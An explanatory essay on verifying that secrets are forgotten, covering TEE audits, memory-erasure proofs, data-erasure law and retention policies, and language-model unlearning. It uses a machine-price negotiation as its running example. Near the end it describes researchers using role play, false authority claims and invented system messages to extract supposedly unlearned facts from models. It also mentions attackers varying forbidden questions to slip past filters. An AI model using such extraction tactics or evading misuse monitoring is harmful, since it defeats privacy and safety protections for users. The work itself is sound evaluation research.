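These services handle one request at a time, but a buyer's agent may work for weeks. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, the seller also needs assurance about the storage that holds them. The attestation also doesn't cover any outside tool to which the agent sends the price.

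### Trusting the reviewers and the chip maker

A seller that relies on a TEE no longer has to trust the buyer's company, but it must trust whoever reviewed the program. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that an audit before the service's launch found 28 problems, eight of them serious.

In one case, the server loaded some settings after the chip had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to run extra code, for example to record every message, without changing the fingerprint. The attestation contained no random number from the user's app, so anyone who broke into one TEE once could have reused its attestation indefinitely to run a fake server. The app also relied on what a chip reported about its own security updates, when it should have checked AMD's signed certificate.

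In all three cases, the user's app would have accepted the attestation. A seller's agent that only checked signatures would have missed the problems too. Whether a language model gives an attestation the right weight is a separate question.

Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and gave its reasons. According to *Writing Help*, from the news site heise online, this audit and NCC Group's found 49 problems in total. Trail of Bits still thinks TEEs can make private AI features possible, because the faults lay in Meta's implementation rather than in the idea of a TEE. But it expects other companies to make the same subtle mistakes. NCC Group (2025), whose consultants spent 115 working days on the WhatsApp service, warned that no such review could be exhaustive.

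The seller also has to trust the chip maker. The chip has to process the price in readable form, so its designer could build in a hidden way to send data out. Anderson and colleagues see no practical way to avoid this for AI models. In theory, a server could compute on encrypted data, or several companies could share the work so that none of them sees the whole. But running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation than the simple tasks these methods can handle today.

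Outsiders also have little information for judging the chips. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that Apple and Google have published little about how they added these protections to their own processors. In its own data centres, Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the servers, so a user has to trust one company for everything. The arrangement with Google is better in this respect, because a dishonest manufacturer would need a second manufacturer's help to fake the attestation for the most sensitive components.

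Researchers have also broken TEEs from AMD and Intel using physical access to the hardware. AMD's stated threat model doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks, according to Trail of Bits, so Meta had to add its own controls on which processors to trust. Apple, which makes its own chips, accepts that a skilled attacker with physical access might extract data from a server. It takes detailed images of each server's components before sealing the server and fitting a tamper switch, and an outside observer monitors the checks when servers arrive at the data centre. Apple also hides who sent each request, so an attacker who breaks into one server can't direct a particular person's requests to it.

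The server's location therefore matters a good deal in the milling machine case. The buyer has the strongest motive to open the server, and also has the best opportunity if it is in the buyer's building. A data centre run by a third company is safer, and Stephenson and colleagues recommend asking for "proof of cloud", evidence that protects against physical access. A seller that trusts no chip maker would need another approach, such as making the buyer's device overwrite its whole memory.

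## The view that a machine can prove its memory was overwritten

A device with 2 GB of memory can't store anything else while it holds 2 GB of random data. Some cryptographers therefore suggest that the checker choose random data, have the holder's device fill its whole memory with it, and then test whether the device still has it. If it does, whatever was in the memory before is gone. They call this a *proof of secure erasure*. The data has to be random because a device could compress data with patterns and keep the old information in the space it saved.

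The seller has to know how much memory the device has and that no other machine can help the device during the test. The seller doesn't have to trust the chip or its maker, as it would with a TEE, or know what the buyer's software does.

### A protocol for sensors

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) introduced the method for cheap sensors and controllers, whose operators may want to remove malware before installing new software. In the simplest version, the checker sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and the device sends them all back. If the device secretly keeps the 16-bit price, it has no room for 16 of the random bits and has to guess them, with a 1 in 65,536 chance of getting them all right. More computing power doesn't help, because the device can't calculate random bits it didn't store.

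Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik looked for a shorter reply. An ordinary hash of the data wouldn't prove that the memory was overwritten, because the device could calculate it piece by piece as the bits arrive, without storing them. They used a keyed hash, which can't be calculated without a key, and made the last bits of the random data the key. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, and by then it must have stored everything else. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the fastest of three keyed hashes took another 28 seconds.

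Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has modified the hardware. A hidden memory chip would defeat the test, and they note that no software test can rule one out. They also assume that the erasing program is stored in a small read-only part of the memory, and that the device communicates only with the checker.

The program also needs some working memory, 200 bytes in the simplest version, which is more than enough to store the price. Perito and Tsudik suggest making the device send back the contents of its working memory as well. On an honest device, those contents depend only on what the checker sent, so the checker can predict them.

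### Keeping out a helper

A device can cheat by forwarding the random data to another computer, keeping the price, and getting the answers from that computer. Perito and Tsudik proposed jamming the device's radio to prevent this. Trujillo-Rasua (2019), in *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, objected that attackers can get around jamming and that it may be illegal on some frequencies. Trujillo-Rasua also proved, in a simplified model of cryptography, that no protocol works if the other computer can be right next to the checker, but that a secure protocol exists if it has to stay at least some fixed distance away.

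Distance matters because signals take time to travel. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, used this to design the first protocols that limit a cheater's chances to a known figure even when it has outside help. They work like this:

1. The device fills its memory with data that the checker has determined.
2. The checker asks for the contents of one location, chosen at random.
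3. The device has to reply correctly before a timeout, which leaves it enough time to read its own memory but not to consult another machine.
4. The checker repeats steps 2 and 3 with new random locations.

The helper may do anything it likes before each question, including telling the device what to store. It just can't answer the question in time. If the device has kept a fraction *f* of its memory for other purposes, its chance of getting through *r* questions is roughly

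$$(1-f)^r$$

In Bursuc and colleagues' example, malware occupies 6 KB of a device with 100 KB of memory. It has a 94% chance of escaping detection after one question, but less than a 0.1% chance after 112. They estimate that asking 128 questions over Bluetooth would take about ten seconds.

The seller's agent couldn't run this test over the internet, because replies often take tens of milliseconds, which would give the buyer's machine time to consult a nearby server. The seller would need a small device close to the buyer's machine, and would have to know that it was testing the right machine, since the buyer could fill an empty server and leave the one storing the price untouched. Bursuc and colleagues assume that the checker can identify the machine being tested by some other means, such as looking at it.

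### Calculating the data on the device

Sending enough random data to fill a large machine's memory takes a long time. *Memory Wipes* (2026), the engineering firm Amodo Design's account of its experiments with AI servers, puts the memory of a full rack at about 500 TB. A typical data-centre link would take two to three hours to deliver that much.

Alternatively, the checker can send a short random number, the *seed*, from which the device calculates the data to fill its memory. But a dishonest device could then keep the seed and the price, leave the rest of its memory unfilled, and calculate each answer when the checker asks for it. The protocol therefore needs data that are quick to look up but slow to recalculate.

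*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) describes two early protocols for proving that memory was erased. Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs published one in 2011 whose running time grows with the square of the memory size. Karvelas and Kiayias published a much faster one in 2014, but it can guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

Bursuc and colleagues' solution uses a *graph*, a set of points joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. The device calculates a *label* for each point *n*:

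$$L(n) = H\big(n \,\|\, L(p_1) \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, L(p_k)\big)$$

Here *H* is a hash function determined by the seed, *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the points with arrows leading to *n*, and the double bars mean that the device joins the items end to end before hashing them. The device therefore can't calculate a point's label without the labels of the points that lead to it. When it has finished, it stores a chosen set of labels large enough to fill the memory.

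The shape of the graph matters a great deal. If the points formed a single chain, a cheater could store every tenth label, recalculate any of the others with at most nine hashes, and have 90% of its memory free. Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph in which many long paths cross, so that no such selection works. Say the checker may ask for any of μ labels, and a cheater stores only *s* labels, chosen from anywhere in the graph. At least μ − *s* of the labels that the checker may ask for then lie at the end of a path of γ (gamma) or more hashes that the cheater would have to redo. More processors are little help with such a path, since each hash needs the result of the one before. If *q* is the number of hashes that the device can do before the timeout, the cheater can't recalculate a missing label in time as long as

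$$q < \gamma$$

The device also has to calculate the labels with little spare memory, because the price could survive in any memory set aside for the calculation. With Bursuc and colleagues' graph, the device can overwrite old labels with new ones as it goes. Their test program took up 3.4 KB and filled a simulated 32 KB memory in a quarter of a second on a desktop computer.

Gil-Pons and colleagues later tried seven erasure protocols, including those of Bursuc and colleagues, on three small commercial microcontrollers. All seven were feasible, although they took several seconds on slow devices. No protocol was best in every setting.

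### From sensors to AI servers

An AI server has about a million times as much memory as those microcontrollers, and the memory is harder to reach. The operating system decides where an ordinary program's data are stored, and it may move some of the data to disk without notifying the program. Amodo Design therefore built its erasing program into the core of the operating system. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, the program overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory and all of an attached solid-state drive. The device has to fill every part of its memory before the checker tests any of them. Otherwise, it could keep the price by moving it to a part that wasn't being tested.

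Amodo Design then measured how fast a server with NVIDIA H200 chips could calculate labels. With 32 bytes per label, 130 GiB of memory holds about 4.4 billion of them. But most labels in the graph exist only to make the stored ones hard to recalculate, and the device overwrites them along the way. With a single graph for the whole memory, the device would have to calculate about 9.1 trillion labels, or 2,084 for each one it stores. At the measured speed of 40.9 million hashes per second, that would take

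$$\frac{9.1\times 10^{12}}{40.9\times 10^{6}}\ \text{seconds} \approx 61\ \text{hours}$$

The remedy is to divide the memory into chunks, each with its own graph. Bursuc and colleagues count about 2(*k*² + *k* + 3) hashes per label for a graph that stores 2ᵏ labels. That is 2,118 hashes per label for 2³² labels, roughly the whole memory, but 550 for 2¹⁶, or 65,536, labels. The chunks don't depend on one another, so the processor can work on many at once. Amodo Design used 32 threads.

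The chunks can't be too small, however, because in this design γ equals the number of labels that a chunk stores. Amodo Design assumed a timeout of one millisecond, which gives

$$q = 40.9\times 10^{6}\times 0.001 = 40{,}900$$

The number of labels in a chunk has to be a power of two, and 65,536 is the smallest one above 40,900. With chunks half that size, γ would be 32,768, and a cheater could recalculate a missing label in time.

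The margin is fairly thin, since a processor that hashed about 60% faster than the checker assumed could cheat. A shorter timeout would widen it. Amodo Design considers a timeout of a millisecond generous, because fast data-centre switches add only microseconds and reading the memory takes about a tenth of a microsecond. The server's graphics chips could also help its main processor to cheat, so Amodo Design used a different hash function for each type of chip, chosen to run fast on that type and slowly on the other.

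Amodo Design estimates from these tests that an NVIDIA GB200 compute tray, one of the servers in a rack, could overwrite its working memory in 2,565 seconds, or about 43 minutes. This estimate replaces the figure in the first version of its post, which left out part of the security requirement.

The estimate of 43 minutes doesn't include the disks. The drive in Amodo Design's test was advertised at 4,000 MB per second, but after about 12 GiB it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Filling all 1 TB took about 95 minutes. A GB200 system with 15 TB of storage could take more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

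The checker also has to compute the correct answers. To find one label, it has to recalculate the chunk that contains it, which takes about 36 million hashes, or just under a second at the speed Amodo Design measured. It can do this while the device is still filling its memory, and it can skip every chunk it won't query.

### What the wipe leaves behind

A wipe always leaves some memory unerased, because the erasing program, the operating system and the drivers have to stay in memory while it runs. Drives and other components also run on firmware, which has its own storage. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo Design lists wiping it as an open problem.

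Estimates of the remainder differ widely. An early reading of Amodo Design's results put it at more than 100 TB for a full rack. That figure counts the spare flash memory inside solid-state drives, which the computer can't normally reach but someone who reprogrammed the drives might use. Amodo Design's current figure of less than 1 GiB in total is a target it expects to reach with a minimal version of Linux, not a measurement. A smaller operating system wouldn't reduce the spare flash. Keeping the drives out of the servers would deal with that problem and with the 24-hour wait, and Amodo Design plans to look into data centres built that way.

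Whether 1 GiB matters depends on the size of the secret. A trillion-weight model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per weight, so it wouldn't fit in 1 GiB, but the price easily would.

Random questions have the same weakness. On a machine with 130 GiB of memory, about 900 questions will catch a holder that keeps back 1 GiB with 99.9% probability. But a holder that wants to hide only the price can discard a single label to make room for it. The checker would then have to ask about that one label out of 4.4 billion, and a million random questions would include it only about 0.02% of the time. Perito and Tsudik's simplest protocol does much better because the checker reads back every bit, but the price could still survive in memory that the random data never reached.

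The theory also has a gap, because the formula for a cheater's chances assumes that the cheater never guesses labels or answers. Bursuc and colleagues find this assumption plausible, but without it they can prove only a weaker result. For the memory and label sizes in Amodo Design's example, that result guarantees erasure of only about four fifths of the memory. No known attack exploits the difference, and they leave closing the gap to later work.

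Overwriting may also leave physical traces of the old data. Gil-Pons and colleagues point out that these protocols don't try to stop someone with laboratory equipment from recovering those traces.

### One machine at one moment

A successful test shows that the checker's data filled nearly all of the device's memory while the device was answering. It does not show whether any copies left the device before the wipe.

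The buyer will also want to use its machine again, so it has to move its operating system, models and business records somewhere else before the wipe and load them back afterwards. If the price is among those records, it returns to the machine with them. The seller would therefore have to monitor everything that leaves the machine once the price arrives and everything that comes back after the wipe. For this reason, Amodo Design treats memory wipes as one part of a larger system that would also include devices that record network traffic and repeat runs of some of the computations. Such a system might one day help states check an agreement on AI.

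For the milling machine, the two companies could instead hold the talks on a small computer bought for the purpose. The seller would inspect it beforehand to check how much memory it had and that it had no wireless connection. The two agents would negotiate on it, display either an agreed price or "no deal", and then fill the memory with random data from a device the seller had brought. This would take minutes, and the buyer would have no records to load back. The seller would still rely on its own inspection of the hardware, and on nobody having copied the price from the computer before the wipe began.

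## The view that audits and law must do the work

Companies that share secrets usually rely on a contract rather than inspecting each other's computers, and if one side breaks it, the other can sue. Tax offices and bank supervisors work in a similar way, reading records, questioning staff, checking a sample of cases and punishing the cheats they find. People who favour this approach see no reason to treat forgetting differently. They accept that nobody can prove the buyer's company has no copy of the $41,000 figure, but they want the risk of punishment to outweigh the benefit of keeping one.

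Whether it is a bad bet depends largely on the chance of discovery. Knowing the price is worth at most $9,000 to the buyer, the gap between the asking price and the seller's minimum. If *q* is the probability that somebody finds out and *C* is what the buyer then loses, keeping the price doesn't pay as long as

$$(1-q)\times 9{,}000 \le q\,C$$

Stephenson and colleagues applied the same reasoning to companies that run TEEs. A penalty of $81,000 is enough if the chance of discovery is 10%, but at 1% it has to be $891,000. That is many times the value of the machine, and a court might well refuse to enforce a contract with a penalty that large.

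Courts can also question people under oath. Copying a file leaves no mark on the original disk, but somebody in the company usually has to order, make or use the copy. Questioning is less useful if the buyer's agent keeps the price on its own initiative and no employee knows.

### What the law requires

In Europe, the main duty to forget comes from Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explains how it works in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). A person can demand erasure on any of six grounds, such as that the organisation no longer needs the data or that the person has withdrawn consent. The organisation can refuse on five grounds, including freedom of expression, a legal duty to keep the data, and the need to bring or defend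 a legal claim. It normally has one month to respond. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 17 protects only information about people. A company's minimum price for a milling machine would normally fall outside it, so the seller would have to rely on a contract or on trade-secret law.

The United States has no general federal equivalent, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which it had accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos after users deactivated their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and any models or algorithms developed from users' facial data without their consent. Destroying a whole model removes the need to check whether unlearning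 worked, but the company could still have kept a copy.

Everalbum had to confirm the deletions in written statements sworn under penalty of perjury. European regulators also rely mainly on paperwork. Under the GDPR, organisations must be able to show that they comply, and the EDPB advises them to verify each erasure and keep evidence of it. The EDPB also commends software that automatically records every deletion, but a dishonest holder can falsify those records. The threat of prosecution helps only if the person who signs the statement knows the truth and fears getting caught.

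### What 32 regulators found

In 2025, thirty-two European privacy authorities jointly examined how organisations handle erasure. They contacted 7,943 organisations and received 764 replies. Four of the authorities that wrote to the most organisations got response rates of 0.6% to 14%. The European Data Protection Board suggests that some organisations may not have replied because they had no procedure for erasure or feared an investigation. If so, the replies probably make compliance look better than it is.

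The authorities relied mainly on a questionnaire. Some also asked for internal documents, while others let organisations answer anonymously. Nine authorities ran formal investigations, and those that opened new ones each audited between three and nine organisations. The exercise therefore mostly measured what organisations said about how they delete data.

Even on that evidence, almost two thirds of the authorities rated compliance as only "average". Seventeen reported organisations with no procedure for erasure requests, or with an incomplete or outdated one. Half raised concerns about backups. Many organisations had no specific way of removing a person's data from backups, and some simply waited for a newer backup to overwrite the old one. One organisation believed that personal data in emails didn't count. Others closed a user's account but kept the data, or claimed to have anonymised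 data when they had only masked part of it.

These failures seem to come from careless holders, and an inspector with a checklist could find most of them. The EDPB's list of good practices includes sending staff fake erasure requests to see whether they follow the procedure. An inspector with access to the databases could go further by planting a fictitious record, requesting its deletion and then searching for it.

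The penalties in the review are less encouraging. A Finnish parking company was fined €75,000, later reduced to €70,000, partly for keeping data it no longer needed. A Dutch recruitment company paid €6,000 for ignoring erasure requests. A penalty of that size would deter the milling machine's buyer only if the buyer expected to be caught more than half the time. Authorities may close a case without a penalty if the organisation deletes the data during the investigation, and Ireland's authority settled most complaints amicably. *C* may be close to zero for a holder that expects such treatment.

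The chance of discovery may be low too, because enforcement often starts with a complaint. People complain when a company refuses or ignores their deletion request, but someone who receives a false confirmation has no obvious reason to complain.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

The law sometimes forces a holder to break its promise to delete data. The New York Times and other news organisations, which had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, feared that it was destroying evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a US magistrate judge, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, 2025). Wang wanted to know whether the deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US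 chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

A few days later, the court refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to the law firm Duane Morris' summary, *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. A person who deleted a chat that June was therefore relying on a promise that OpenAI could no longer legally keep. They could have learned this from the news or the court file, but not by testing the model.

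That autumn the two sides negotiated the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which released OpenAI from the duty to preserve new data as of 26 September, about four and a half months after that duty began. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. MLex reports that it also had to continue preserving outputs from certain accounts. In an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the newspaper was still demanding a set of user data dating from April to September.

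The order covered OpenAI's Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscribers and most API customers, according to a list from OpenAI that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. It exempted Enterprise and Edu customers, and API customers with zero data retention. A company that never stores a conversation has no log that a court can order it to preserve, although a court could in principle order it to start keeping one. Not storing conversations is therefore a stronger protection against a later legal demand than deleting them.

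Supporters of audits can also take encouragement from the case, because a court publicly gained some authority over logs that no customer could inspect. The same power could help the seller if it sued the buyer for keeping a record of the price.

### Promises that cover less than users think

An auditor can check only whether a company does what it promised, and the promise may be narrower than it sounds. A ChatGPT memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. Rojas (2026), in *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, points out that the option "delete and turn off memory" deletes the memory summary but not the past chats. If the user later turns memory back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats.

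To remove a fact completely, the user has to delete the memory summary and every chat and file that contains the fact, including archived chats. They also have to disconnect any linked app that holds it. OpenAI may still keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

Opting out of training has a similar gap. It stops OpenAI from training on new chats but doesn't withdraw earlier ones, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). Contractors were reviewing real conversations for OpenAI, and memory summaries could give them more context about a user even after OpenAI had removed the username.

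If OpenAI follows its published rules, an auditor would find no violation in any of this, even if it surprised the user. The seller can avoid the problem by writing a contract that lists every place where the price might be stored and sets a deadline for deleting it from each.

### Misuse monitoring against non-retention

A provider may also have a good reason to remember. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and replies from its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers that previously had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks show up only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. Each one looks like an isolated odd request, and a system that deletes each one immediately can't detect the pattern.

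Anthropic put the kind of controls on the stored data that an auditor would want. Its employees could read a conversation only if Anthropic's systems had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. A small group of approved reviewers read these conversations using software that prevented copying, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic would delete the data automatically after 30 days unless a safety investigation or a legal duty required keeping it.

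In August, OpenAI was testing a different approach, a system that looks for patterns across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or replies. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the data can stay on the customer's infrastructure, or with OpenAI under encryption keys that the customer controls. A week earlier, Anthropic had written that it expected its own rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but considered it essential.

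*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a compromise that Anthropic had designed with more than 100 customers by September. From 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and replies on their own servers, Bonifacic reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026). Automated systems scan the stored conversations and warn the customer if they find a suspicious pattern. Pogorelec adds in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) that the warnings contain no prompts or replies, and that neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

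| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | Nobody on the provider's side, apart from stated exceptions | Nobody, apart from the same exceptions |
| 30-day rule, June 2026 | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in certain cases |
| Customer storage, November 2026 | The customer | Automated systems and the customer's own staff |

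The 30-day minimum remains the default for the Mythos and Fable models, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. For a limited time, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention while they move to the new system. Even under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic can keep the results of its automated safety checks.

Customer storage protects the buyer's company from Anthropic, but it doesn't protect the seller from the buyer's company. If the buyer's agent runs on such a model, the full transcript of the talks, including the $41,000 figure, is stored in the buyer's cloud account under the buyer's keys. Under the old 30-day rule, the provider's copy would at least have been out of the buyer's direct control. "Zero retention" here means that the provider retains nothing, so the seller has to ask separately what the customer keeps.

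### Did a mathematician's prompts reach a model?

A dispute in September 2026 shows how hard it is for an outsider to find out what happened to information already given to an AI company. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were working privately to show that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", meaning that a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. They used several AI models, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, and put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. By mid-August they had a proof for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, under a smooth outside force.

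On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof of blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, also with a smooth outside force. This solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress the week before and had adopted their method. He considered the outside force telling because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. He had asked OpenAI whether its model had access to the pair's Codex prompts, which he had thought were private. He says OpenAI told him that the model didn't look up user data, but did not answer his question about training. He says he does not know whether OpenAI used the prompts.

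OpenAI acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort, which began on 1 September. But in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, or accessed any specific user data to solve the problem. It gave different groups of agents all the official versions of the problem, including those without an outside force. Its agents first solved the Euler problem without a force, which is a different result from the pair's. About 10,000 agents then worked in the group that solved Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told reporters that the model's Euler proof used entirely different methods from the pair's. But according to Scientific American, the Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs.

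OpenAI has made two statements about training. In its announcement, it said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. In a firmer statement, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI said it was impossible for Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months to have influenced the system in any way, including through training.

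Both statements can be true, because the pair had worked on the problem for most of a year. Their August breakthrough falls within the two months, but most of their earlier groundwork doesn't, so any remaining doubt would concern the groundwork. De-identification may also explain why OpenAI can't be more definite, since a company that has removed the names from its training data may struggle to find out whose conversations it used.

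To decide the matter, an outsider would have to answer several questions:

| Question | Evidence needed | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Did staff or agents read the prompts? | Access logs for the Codex records, and logs of everything the agents opened | Copies stored outside the logged systems |
| Did a model train on them? | The pair's privacy settings, and all the training data for the model and its predecessors, searched for the pair's ideas | Paraphrases, or text from another model that had trained on the drafts |
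| Did the training make a difference? | Repeated attempts by a never-exposed control | Small effects, since success may depend partly on luck |
| Did the method arrive by word of mouth? | Staff messages and every prompt written after the rumour | Conversations that nobody wrote down |

OpenAI writes that it offered to show the pair all the prompts it had used. That would help with the last question but not with the second. Searching the training data is more realistic than training a second frontier model without the drafts. Buckmaster could supply the text to search for, so OpenAI wouldn't need to have kept the prompts. It would need to have kept the training data, and the outsider would need to know that the data was complete. A hash published before the dispute would show that OpenAI hadn't altered the data since publishing the hash, but not that the data was complete.

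The pair could have made the search easier by putting a random code in their drafts, as Zhang, Das and colleagues recommend for data owners. But de-identification might have removed the code, and a model can learn a method without memorising the code next to it.

### Inspectors inside the laboratories

A court could order OpenAI to produce this evidence, but only after somebody sued. Late in 2026, two AI companies created another possible way to get such evidence by letting outside evaluators work inside them. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom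 to publish.

OpenAI followed in November, making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes these agreements. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request that publication be delayed.

Evaluators in that position could investigate Buckmaster's question much better than he can. They could search the training data for passages from his drafts and publish a yes or no without revealing anything else about the model. But the agreed scope would have to include training data and customer records, and giving the evaluators customers' conversations would weaken the privacy they were supposed to check. Unlike a bank examiner, who has legal powers, these evaluators have only the access that the companies agreed to give them. An outsider such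 as Buckmaster is not a party to the agreements and can't require anyone to investigate.

Auditors of AI models work at the companies that develop them, but the seller's price may be in a supplier profile on the buyer's own server. To have that server checked, the seller would need a contract that gives an independent auditor the right to visit the buyer. Suppose the buyer's company has had 1,000 failed deals and forgot to delete the price in 5% of them. An auditor who checks 59 deals at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of these failures. If the company deleted every price except this seller's, the auditor would have about a 6% chance of picking the right deal, and would then find the price only if the company had left it where the auditor looked.

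## Whether tests find what a model's weights still hold

An auditor can search a supplier database for the figure 41,000, but can't search a model's weights in the same way, because training spreads what a model learns across millions or billions of numbers. If the buyer's company trained a language model on the talks and then ran an unlearning program on it, somebody has to test the result. People who think tests are enough would ask the model for the price and take its failure to answer as a good sign. Sceptics reply that the weights may still encode the price. Researchers can settle part of this dispute by taking models that pass the usual tests and trying harder to get the information back.

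### How unlearning works

For language models, most methods of approximate unlearning train the existing model a little further. The simplest, *gradient ascent*, runs ordinary training backwards, so that the model predicts the unwanted text worse at each step:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Here θ is the weights, η is the step size and *L* is the loss on the text to be forgotten. The method has no rule for when to stop, and it quickly damages other knowledge. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, used it to remove 100 historical facts from a model with 3 billion weights. The model's accuracy on related questions that it should still have answered fell from 60% to zero.

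*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) pushes less hard as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. At one common setting, the push is proportional to *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the answer's current probability divided by its original one. This falls from 1/2 at the start to about 1/100 once the answer is a hundred times less likely. SimNPO is a simpler version that doesn't need the original model for comparison. Both are usually combined with extra training on a *retain set*, examples of what the model should still be able to do.

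Another method, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), scrambles the representations in the model's layers, called *hidden states*, whenever the model reads text on the unwanted topic. It is designed to leave them unchanged for all other text.

### What the scores measure

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | How researchers test it |
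|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Facts about some of 200 invented authors | Questions about the authors, and the probabilities of right and wrong answers |
| MUSE | BBC news articles, or the Harry Potter books | Continuing a passage word for word, and questions about the contents |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | Multiple-choice questions |

TOFU comes closest to the never-exposed standard. Its authors don't exist, so no model can have read about them before the experiment, and researchers can easily train a control that never sees the ones to be forgotten. For each question they calculate a *truth ratio*, which compares the probability a model gives to wrong answers with the probability it gives to a reworded correct one. *Forget quality* then measures whether the unlearned model's truth ratios look like the control's. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026),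 in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, point out that it is a p-value. It comes from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks at the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{unlearned}}(x) - F_{\text{control}}(x)\right|$$

A forget quality of 0.999 therefore means that two sets of truth ratios from the same distribution would show a gap at least this large 99.9% of the time, not that the model has forgotten 99.9% of anything. The test is also easy to pass when there are few questions. In TOFU's smallest version, which has 40, the gap has to reach about 0.30 before the p-value drops below 0.05. With 400 questions, about 0.10 is enough.

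Results also vary widely between experiments. When SimNPO was used to remove a tenth of the authors, it scored 0.984 on a 3-billion-weight model in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) and about 5 × 10⁻²⁴ on the 7-billion-weight model that Di Gennaro and colleagues used.

MUSE scores also need to be compared with a control's score rather than with zero, because some of the answers are common knowledge or easy to guess. Di Gennaro and colleagues' control, retrained without the BBC articles, still scored 33 out of 100 on questions about them, compared with 66 for the model trained on them.

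### Asking in other words

Gupta and colleagues used a second language model to try to extract facts from four models that had unlearned two of the fictional authors in TOFU. The second model disguised the 40 questions with role play, false claims of authority, invented system messages and other methods, and revised the prompts that failed. One of the four models, unlearned with SimNPO, had a forget quality of 0.999. It still correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of the fictional author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti when the prompt said the question was important and for academic research.

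Anyone could guess that from the name, but other disclosures are harder to attribute to guessing. A model unlearned with a related method, which had a forget quality of 0.919, gave the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, as the same author's award. When asked how the other author identified in terms of gender, the SimNPO model repeated the odd answer from its training data, "LGBTQ+".

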